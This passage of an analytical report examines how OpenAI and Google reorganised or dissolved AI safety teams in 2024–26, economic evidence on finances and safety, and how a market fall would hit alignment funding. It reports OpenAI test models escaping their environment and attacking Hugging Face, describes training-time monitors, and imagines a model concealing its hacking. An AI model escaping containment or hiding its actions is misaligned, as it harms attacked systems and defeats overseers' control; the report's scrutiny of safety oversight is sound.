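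OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven people, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. It explained OpenAI's goals to staff and the public, and was supposed to help keep AGI development in line with human interests. When OpenAI closed the team, it said the members would do similar work in other teams and called the change routine for a fast-growing business (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*). The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", a role studying how the world would respond to AGI, and resigned five months later.

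Closing Mission Alignment probably affected OpenAI's research much less than closing Superalignment had in 2024. Gizmodo's timeline of OpenAI's safety departures calls Mission Alignment an apparent successor to Superalignment, but the teams were similar mostly in name. Mission Alignment had six or seven people and a large communications role, so it could not have replaced Superalignment's 25 researchers.

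### Safety joins the research division

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, left the company. His responsibilities had included alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Saachi Jain took over as interim head of safety systems, under Glaese.

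Chen explained the change by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Gizmodo's writer thought this could be sensible in an immature industry and said there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was removing safety checks to release products faster.

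After the merger, Glaese had to weigh research progress against safety within a single job, where previously two executives might have argued about it. As far as outsiders can tell, the merger did not remove anyone's task.

### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to judge whether new models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to design safeguards. The company's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level requires.

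The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate leads for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that its leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. TNW published that reply on 18 August, and the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

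The accounts differ mainly on whether the arrangement still amounts to a team. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from its rival Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, moved after about five months to study AI systems that improve themselves. In its reply, OpenAI named Jain but did not mention a new head of Preparedness. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and specialists still test for each kind of danger. But Jain, who has many other duties, now seems to be responsible for comparing the dangers and judging the model as a whole. The Financial Times therefore has a reasonable case that something ended, even if OpenAI kept the name and the people.

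### Google's responsibility team

In early September 2026, Google moved an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

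Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and less aware of what the builders of Gemini, Google's main AI model, were doing. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that some asked to join research groups instead. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes another fear, that the team would become worse at detecting threats.

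Google had offered only a general assurance at the start of August, when Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as DeepMind's chief executive. Kavukcuoglu said the laboratory's mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In the same statement, he named the Gemini roadmap as the "primary focus" and called for "absolute intention and velocity". He made the statement before the news about the responsibility team and did not address the staff's worry about losing access.

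Google's own reasoning in 2024 supports that worry. Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If being close to the models helped then, moving 90 people away from them two years later probably does some harm. Good access rules could reduce that harm. A tester in global affairs who can run every new version of Gemini may learn more than one who sits beside the engineers but sees only the finished model.

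### Central teams and embedded specialists

OpenAI and Google took opposite sides of an old argument about whether safety staff should work in a central team or be embedded in product or research teams. A central team is separate from the people who build products and looks across all the products.

Central teams are easier to keep independent, because an embedded specialist's manager usually has a launch date to meet and may also decide the specialist's pay and promotion. A central team can also see dangers that no single specialist would. Suppose one specialist finds that a model is just below the company's limit for hacking, another finds that it can work alone for days, and a third finds that it sometimes hides what it has done. Each result might be acceptable by itself, but a model with all three traits could break into a computer system and conceal it. Someone needs the time and authority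 to combine the findings. TNW adds that regulators, reporters and staff could hold a named team responsible for a decision to release a model.

Embedded specialists hear about problems sooner, understand the engineers' choices better, and can fix problems while a model is still in training. People can file a central team's warnings and forget them. The argument for embedding is stronger when development is fast, because a central review that takes six weeks will always be out of date if engineers produce an important new version every month.

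The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, counts against relying on a central team. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked the site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out. The Preparedness team still existed when those signs appeared. It may never have seen them, or it may have seen them and lacked the power to act, and each problem would need a different remedy.

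Being in Google's global affairs organisation could protect the team from product managers, because global affairs has no model to launch. A similar position may have protected Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. But global affairs has its own interest in the results, so the team could end up far from the engineers without becoming independent. A tester who finds that Gemini gives dangerous help with a nerve agent would report it to an organisation whose lobbyists may be telling legislators that Google's safeguards are adequate.

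### OpenAI's delays in August 2026

OpenAI announced two delays within three weeks of the reported split of its Preparedness team, which is some evidence of how the new arrangement is working.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

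Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It was still holding off on its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research".

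The company also funded new automated systems that monitor its most capable models during training and testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That figure can't be compared directly with the promise to Superalignment, because the totals are different. Still, OpenAI found the computing power for monitoring within weeks of an attack that had made the need obvious, while a long-range research team had struggled to get chips for ten months. Monitoring is part of operations, and after July the company could hardly train its models without it.

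The August delays show that OpenAI could still stop a model after splitting up the Preparedness team's work, which refutes the strongest claim against the reorganisation. They are weaker evidence that the new structure works as well as the old one. OpenAI made its decision on Astra about a week after the reported split, following rules it had first published in December 2023, and many of the same people probably ran the tests. The Hugging Face attack had also drawn legislators' and regulators' attention, so ignoring the rules would have been unusually risky for a company about to sell shares.

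OpenAI may also have acted one model too late. Some experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed the company's own limit. OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower, at "High", and Astra had no part in the attack. It is unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face fit the framework's wording, "of all severity levels". A vague limit gives whoever applies it a lot of discretion, so that person's independence matters more.

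The wider slowdown is a harder test. OpenAI held back its largest training run to gather evidence about alignment and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, so the decision probably relied more on judgement than on a prewritten rule. TNW suggested judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it, and OpenAI announced this one itself. But it gave no dates for the two-week pause in training, which may have begun before the split. Both delays also happened while memories of the attack were fresh and revenue was high. Holding back a profitable model in a quiet year, with a rival about to release a similar one, would be much stronger evidence of who has authority inside OpenAI.

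### Product priorities, the listing and personal disputes

Competition for chips and attention explains more of these changes than a shortage of money does. OpenAI had plenty of investment in 2023 and 2024, but every chip that Superalignment used was unavailable to teams training or running products. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but five of Kahn's sources supported the complaint about computing power. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company closed its video app, Sora. An instruction like that makes long-range research harder to defend, even though it doesn't mention safety.

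OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with some of their researchers about which safety work was useful. After Superalignment closed, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said they wanted to emphasize testing models in development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. Someone with that view could close a long-range team believing that safety would improve.

The planned stock market listing may have influenced the 2026 changes. OpenAI described the Preparedness reorganisation as streamlining, according to TNW, and a simpler company is easier to explain to investors. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes that summer's executive departures mainly to strategy, and one of its sources called them an overdue removal of weak leaders. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left in the same week in August, so safety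 was not the only target. But the listing can't explain the 2024 closures, and splitting up Preparedness saved little if nobody lost a job. Chen said safety staff had to keep up with faster releases, which explains the July merger at least as well as the listing does.

A personal conflict did serious damage to Superalignment. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. According to Kahn's sources, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, and its shortages got worse. One source disputed this, saying the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Both accounts can be partly right if the team already had low priority and then lost the person best able to change that.

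At Google, the most likely cause is pressure to catch up with competitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the wider DeepMind reorganisation followed delays to its models and several prominent departures. That may explain why Kavukcuoglu wanted a laboratory focused on Gemini, but not why the responsibility team went to global affairs when Google already had a central trust and safety team that had taken in other responsibility staff in 2024.

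## Which safety functions survive and which disappear

In the seven cases, companies mostly kept the safety work their business could not run without and mostly closed teams that only gave advice. In the table, "kept" means the work continued at roughly the same scale or grew, and "shrunk" means fewer people did it. "Moved" means the staff joined another part of the organisation, and "ended" means the team closed. A blank cell means there is no good evidence.

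| Function | AI winters | Dot-com bust | Twitter | Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon | TikTok | FTX grantees | OpenAI and Google, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and security | | Kept | | Shrunk | | | |
| Content review, largely by contractors | | | Shrunk (12%) | Shrunk (15%) | Shrunk (41%) | | |
| Safety engineering and testing | Kept | | Shrunk (80%) | Shrunk | | | Moved |
| Privacy and compliance | | Kept | | Kept or shrunk | Kept | | |
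| Policy staff | | | Shrunk (78%) | Shrunk | | | |
| Ethics advice | Kept | | Ended | Ended or moved | | | Ended |
| Long-range research | | Kept | | | | Kept or shrunk | Ended |

More than half the cells in the table are blank, and some of the others are based on a single organisation. The entry for long-range research in the dot-com bust covers only the Singularity Institute, which was little more than one researcher. The entry for ethics advice in the AI winters covers only CPSR, whose members paid for it themselves. The changes in the table also had different causes. OpenAI, Google and TikTok had plenty of money, so their columns show what companies change when they aren't forced to save.

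### Legal duties

Some safety functions required by law held up while those without a legal mandate shrank. TikTok still produces the risk assessments and reports that EU law demands, and Meta promised to keep meeting its legal obligations while it cut a quarter of its workforce.

A law protects a safety function most effectively when it names a post. NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, requires both the makers of health software and the organisations that use it to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026). The officer must be a senior registered clinician and is accountable for the software's safety documents. A hospital that left the post empty would clearly be breaking the rule.

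Evidence against this explanation also comes from TikTok. The number of its EU moderators fell by 41% in two years, while the law still required content review but set no staffing level. A law can also create a role without funding it. The title of *There is literally zero funding* (2026), a study based on interviews with eight people at the EU's trusted flaggers, suggests that the status brings little money. Legal duties seem to preserve whatever an inspector can easily check, such as a named officer, a published report or a response time.

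### Revenue and visible failures

Fraud prevention kept PayPal in business, and companies readily pay for security after a breach. Those that had one typically raised their security budgets by 18%, according to ASIS International's *Cybersecurity Budget Growth Slows but Doesn’t Stall*, which summarises a 2023 survey of 550 security chiefs.

Companies don't always keep the safety work that protects revenue. Twitter cut the staff who dealt with hateful posts, even though advertisers left partly because they feared appearing beside them. Meta is a stronger counterexample because it limited enforcement against scam advertisers to protect revenue. PayPal had to cover stolen payments itself, whereas a scam victim on Facebook loses their own money and the scammer pays Meta for the advertisement. Concern for revenue therefore gives a company a reason to keep safety work when it bears the loss, but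 can give it a reason to limit that work when somebody else does.

A related explanation is that companies keep work when people would notice its absence immediately. This fits Twitter's choice to keep most contract reviewers and lose four out of five safety engineers. It also fits OpenAI, which found computing power for monitoring within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. But TikTok cut reviewers heavily, and PayPal fought fraud even though the first losses took about six months to appear.

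Visibility also depends on the observer. Regulators see how fast TikTok answers government orders, but not how many harmful videos its software misses.

### Cheap staff, senior sponsors and built-in safeguards

Low wages seem to affect who does safety work after a cut more than whether anyone does it. TikTok, for example, planned to give some of its employees' work to contractors. Low pay helps to explain why Twitter kept its contract reviewers, but ethics teams were cheap too, and the advisory council Twitter disbanded was unpaid.

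A senior sponsor seems to have helped Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which reported to the company's president. But a sponsor can fall out with the chief executive, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI. It is also hard to show that sponsorship is why a team survived, because it is easy to find a sponsor in hindsight for any team that lasted. An executive may also back a team because the company needs its work, in which case that need explains the team's survival.

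Safeguards built into a product can outlast the people who made them. PayPal's bank-account check, for example, did not need anyone to defend it when budgets were set. But detection software like Twitter's needs regular updating, and owners can switch a tool off, as Google will do with Perspective API. Meta instead moved safety specialists into product teams, but managers can reassign them.

In nearly all these cases, something besides money changed at the same time. Economists have come closer to isolating the effect of money in industries with long accident records.

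### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injury records from 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, allowing for trends in its industry and state. When a parent company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to cause a missed day of work were 6.5% higher. A workplace with 1,000 employees and the average injury rate would have about 41 injuries a year, so a 5.6% increase would mean two or three more.

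This doesn't prove that debt causes injuries, since bad managers might both borrow too much and run dangerous factories. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unconnected with safety:

- In 2004 a tax holiday let US companies bring home foreign profits at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007–08 credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then.
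- During the 2000s, changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

Each analysis compared workplaces affected by an event with similar ones affected less or not at all. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation improvement in cash flow reduces injuries by 8–12%.

The three tests agree, but each has flaws. In the credit-freeze test, injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis. The oil test covers only 19 affected companies. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, the tax-holiday effect was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models. Still, because the three events were unrelated, these flaws are unlikely to have biased all three results in the same direction.

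An older study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point to its small sample, but also suggest that a company short of money may cut spending in ways that injure workers without breaking the rules inspectors check. If so, a regulator who counts violations could see a good record while safety gets worse. A regulator who relies on TikTok's response times could be misled in the same way.

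### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower, or a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. That estimate is only weakly significant. But the effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which is evidence against the idea that some managers are just good at both profit and safety.

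The link was much stronger at small airlines. Rose also examined less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, and found that each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, 2–3% fewer at midsize ones, and slightly more at large ones. She suggests that large airlines may have had easier access to money or closer supervision from the regulator. Either explanation would matter for AI, because a start-up has less access to money and less supervision than Google does. Airlines decide which incidents to report, so these figures need some caution.

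In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University. Airlines close to their profit goal had more accidents. One possible reason is that managers who have almost reached a target are tempted to cut maintenance or training to reach it, while managers far from the target have less to gain. If so, shareholder pressure would be a danger even at a rich company, and shareholders were pressing Meta and Alphabet hard in 2022.

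### Research budgets in a recession

The closest comparison for alignment research inside companies is other corporate research. In *Research and/or Development?*, Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2024) used confidential census data on about 1,100 US public companies during the 2008 financial crisis. They compared companies in the same industry by how much debt each had due that year relative to its cash. Companies had taken on most of this debt before anyone expected a crisis, so how much came due in 2008 was partly a matter of chance.

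If a company had one standard deviation more of this debt, it cut research, the search for new knowledge, by 14%. It cut development, which turns existing knowledge into products, by a statistically insignificant 1.5%. About two thirds of the savings came from labour costs. Companies that had made cuts did not catch up in 2009.

Companies cut applied research, which aims at a specific commercial goal, at least as heavily as basic research, which has none. This counts against the explanation that companies cut research because it takes longer to pay off. Mezzanotti and Simcoe think competition matters more, because a company that stops developing products falls behind its rivals. NBER's *Financial Stress Can Squeeze the ‘R’ Out of R&D* (2023) reports their conjecture that companies cut development only when their rivals are in similar trouble. On this view, a team like Superalignment was vulnerable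 mainly because closing it did not help a competitor sell a better chatbot.

Recessions don't always harm research, because a company gives up less by turning from production to long-term projects when sales are low. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2008) tested this on 13,000 French companies between 1993 and 2004. It treated a company as short of credit if the company had failed to pay a supplier the year before, because banks see these failures and lend less.

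In companies with access to credit, a 10% fall in sales raised the share of investment going to research and development by about 0.2 percentage points, or 4% of the average share. In companies short of credit, a fall in sales reduced the share, and later growth in sales did not make up for it. The result for companies with access to credit disappeared when Aghion and colleagues accounted for the effect of investment on sales, but the result for companies short of credit did not. *Did financial frictions stifle R&D investment in Europe during the great recession?* also found that European companies short of finance cut research and development disproportionately when credit was tight.

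Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon were in no danger of running out of money in 2022, so the French results suggest that their leaders chose to give up long-range work rather than being forced to by the downturn. Start-ups and grant-funded research groups are more like the French companies that had missed payments.

### Applying this to software and AI

In these studies, a typical change in a company's finances altered injuries or accidents by roughly 5–12%, and research spending by 14%. These effects are far smaller than Twitter's loss of 80% of its safety engineers or the closure of a whole team, but Twitter's finances changed far more than is typical, and injuries are a different measure from jobs. Even so, the studies suggest that a shortage of money usually makes safety somewhat worse at many companies, and that companies usually abolish a team only when there is another cause as well.

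The injury results may not transfer well to software, because the link with debt was stronger in industries with a lot of physical equipment, where a worn machine can hurt someone. But the effect could also be larger in software. Employers bear much of the cost of injuries through higher wages, insurance and lost work, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was about 6% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. Companies let injuries rise despite these costs. A social media company whose mistakes mostly hurt people outside the company has less reason to keep spending on safety, though none of these studies tests whether the effect is larger there.

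Mezzanotti and Simcoe's results transfer more easily, because their sample includes computer and software companies, which cut research while life sciences and chemical companies largely protected it. But alignment research is partly development. Work that makes next month's model follow instructions better helps sell the model, so a company would probably treat it like other product development. Research on controlling systems that don't yet exist is much more like the research that companies cut in 2008.

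### Cuts that nobody reported

Reporters are more likely to cover a team's closure than its survival, so news coverage can make closures look more common than they are. Suppose 200 companies have an ethics team and 20 of them close it in a downturn. If the press covers 18 of the closures and only two of the surviving teams, 90% of the teams in the news will have closed, compared with 10% of all the teams.

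General claims about the field often depend on this kind of coverage. *Building and Governing AI Systems*, a paper on social workers' roles in technology, warns that AI governance jobs are not "stable career territory" and cites a single 2023 source on the layoffs. The warning may well be right, but repeating it adds no new evidence. The roughly 1,200 jobs that Twitter cut were also only about 1% of the field, based on the professional association's estimate, cited by Blackwell, that more than 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide.

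Annual surveys of security chiefs, which don't start from headlines, show that security grew on average in 2023, the year of the largest technology layoffs. According to IANS and Artico Search's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), security budgets grew by an average of 6% that year and security teams by 16%. Only 9% of security chiefs had their budgets cut. The table marks fraud and security as "shrunk" for that period because Meta's layoffs included security staff, so that cell is a misleading guide to other employers.

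The survey is biased because security chiefs who have lost their jobs are unlikely to fill it in, but the bias would have to be enormous to hide a collapse. The 6% growth is smaller after inflation, and it had slowed to 4% by 2025.

The cases contain no such survey of ethics or alignment teams, so the proportion that closed in 2022–23 is unknown. Comparisons within one company are more reliable. Twitter's staff numbers cover both the jobs it kept and those it cut, so they can show which jobs it cut first, but not how common such cuts were at other companies.

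### Whether downturns remove useless work

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that recessions did some good by forcing companies to reorganise and driving out those that couldn't. His view implies that booms fill companies with safety teams that achieve little, and that downturns remove them. Some evidence fits this view. Designers at Microsoft could not see how the company's AI principles applied to their products, and Twitter said it had merged teams that had two leaders. Mezzanotti and Simcoe also found that companies under financial pressure spent less per research worker, which might mean they had become more efficient.

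This works only if managers can tell which work is useless. Open Philanthropy tried to find out by ranking almost all its recent grants before it set a higher standard. There is little sign that the companies did anything similar. Meta disbanded one team even though the team had just halved the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from problem advertisements.

The later results of cuts also count against Schumpeter's view. After companies cut research in 2008, citations to their patents, a rough measure of how useful other inventors found them, were 16–19% lower over the next three to five years. If the companies had dropped only worthless research, their later inventions should not have suffered. Injuries also rose at companies short of cash, which would not have happened if they had cut only wasteful safety spending. The underlying problem, according to Aghion and colleagues,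 is that a company needs money to reorganise, and the companies under most pressure can't borrow it.

There is little evidence that downturns remove useless safety work first, though they surely remove some of it, because they remove work of every kind.

### Ranking the explanations

None of these companies stopped fraud prevention or content review altogether while it stayed in business, but Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Twitch each closed an ethics team within a period of about seven months. The pattern is less clear for safety engineers and policy staff, because most of the evidence comes from Twitter and it would be rash to generalise from one company.

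Direct financial loss fits best of the six explanations. Companies protect safety work when its failure costs them money they can trace, as with stolen payments at PayPal. This also explains why Meta's scam enforcement was weak, which revenue in general does not explain.

Legal duties rank a close second for tasks that the law describes precisely enough to check. They might rank first, but TikTok is the only direct test, and the evidence that it kept its compliance staff is indirect.

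Quick visibility ranks third because it is hard to separate from financial loss, and TikTok's cuts to moderators are evidence against it. Senior sponsors probably made a difference at Microsoft and OpenAI, but these are only two cases, and having a sponsor may be a sign that a team was already important. Building a safeguard into the product preserves it for a while but doesn't protect the jobs of the staff who maintain it. Low staff costs rank last because companies closed several teams that cost them almost nothing.

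A shortage of money affects how much a company cuts, but seems to have less influence on what it cuts first. OpenAI closed advisory and long-range teams while its revenue was growing quickly, much as other companies had closed ethics teams in the downturn.

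## How a market fall would reach alignment work today

In late 2026, AI companies, philanthropists and governments pay for alignment research. A fall in AI shares would affect philanthropy most directly, because the largest donors made their fortunes in technology and much of the new money they hope for depends on shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Company teams and computing

AI companies pay for their own alignment teams and the computing power those teams use, but outsiders know little about how much they spend. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power, according to the research group Epoch AI. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Any alignment experiments were part of the other $4.5 billion. One percent of the $5 billion is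 $50 million, more than most philanthropic funders give to AI safety in a year. Epoch AI has also broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, but none of its categories covers safety.

Other estimates count people or papers. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* counts 1,250 safety researchers worldwide in 2025, when the leading companies employed more than 17,000 people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, thought the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* sorts companies' publications by title, which is a better measure of what they choose to publish than of what they spend. One of the few public funding figures is for the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023. It had just over $10 million, according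 to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and now appears to be winding down.

A fall in share prices alone would not quickly force Anthropic to cut alignment research. Before it listed its shares in November, the company had $131 billion in hand and had taken in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. If revenue disappointed, Anthropic would still owe that money, and research that does not help sell a product would be an obvious thing to cut, as it was for the indebted companies that Mezzanotti and Simcoe studied.

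Anthropic's outside shareholders would find it hard to demand such a cut. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. This protects alignment research from impatient investors, but only as long as the founders and trustees support it.

### Who gives the grants

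Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, publishes a list of AI safety funders. The amounts below are forecasts of what each funder will give this year, taken from the November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
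| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | – |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Six smaller funders | $93 million | Various |
| **Total** | **$1.85 billion** | |

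The total is rough and probably too high. Macroscopic's figure is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare, and Longview's comes from a recruitment page it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI safety grants. Some money is also counted twice, because Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, one of the six smaller funders.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 54% of the total. The bulletin describes Coefficient's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general. But *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and counts biosecurity grants separately. The equivalent figure was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. On either definition, some of the money pays for things other than alignment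 research.

Coefficient expects to promise the $1 billion this year, but grantees will spend some of it later. For example, Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Moskovitz also funds grants outside Coefficient. He is paying $29.0 million (46%) of the $63.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn is paying the rest. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking service. A fall in his wealth could therefore reduce a research group's grants from all three at once, even though they would seem to be independent funders.

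Coefficient Giving's other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, still paid for the rest, about four fifths.

### Government institutes

Governments pay for a smaller part of the work, and politics has affected their institutes more than markets have. Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. In February 2025, Axios reported that the US institute's parent agency was preparing layoffs that would hit the institute hard. That June, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient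 Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the institutes have also struggled to keep staff.

A market fall would probably reach these institutes late, through lower tax revenue and the next budget round. But some government programmes also use company money. The UK institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, is partly backed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued it at $250 million over five years, and the average of $50 million a year is more than the whole Alignment Project. In the United States, a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million. It does not rely on company donations,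 but a researcher with a one-year award has little protection if Congress withdraws its support.

### Anthropic's shares and the money to come

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is about 60 times the total in Manifund's list.

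The pledge is much less certain than a grant. In its filing, Anthropic calls it a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, so nobody knows how much will go to alignment.

The value of the founders' pledge also changes quickly. In late October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price. By 4 December, Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that price the same pledge was worth about $162 billion, roughly twice as much as six weeks earlier, although the founders had not promised any more shares.

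Two other sources of Anthropic money depend on the share price in the same way. The company has put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches the shares donated by about half its staff through a matching scheme. Together, the fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share, and would be worth $136 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's board may also add more shares to the fund when the company's value rises far enough, so the fund could grow fastest in a boom.

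Most of these donors cannot yet protect themselves by selling. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all their shares, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. Some sales can happen earlier. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculates that the number of freely tradable shares could rise from 1.13 billion to 2.75 billion between the listing and early February. If many holders sell, the price could fall just as employees become able to donate.

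AI shares had already fallen sharply that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Another drop on 4 December left it slightly lower still, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

Anthropic's shares sometimes moved differently from the market. On 23 November they lost 1.4% while the Nasdaq gained about 6%. They dropped below the offer price within a week of the listing, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by early December they had risen well above it while the Nasdaq was still low. A few weeks of trading is too little evidence to tell how closely the shares would follow the market in a long downturn. A widespread loss of confidence in AI would probably hurt Anthropic, Nvidia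 and Meta.

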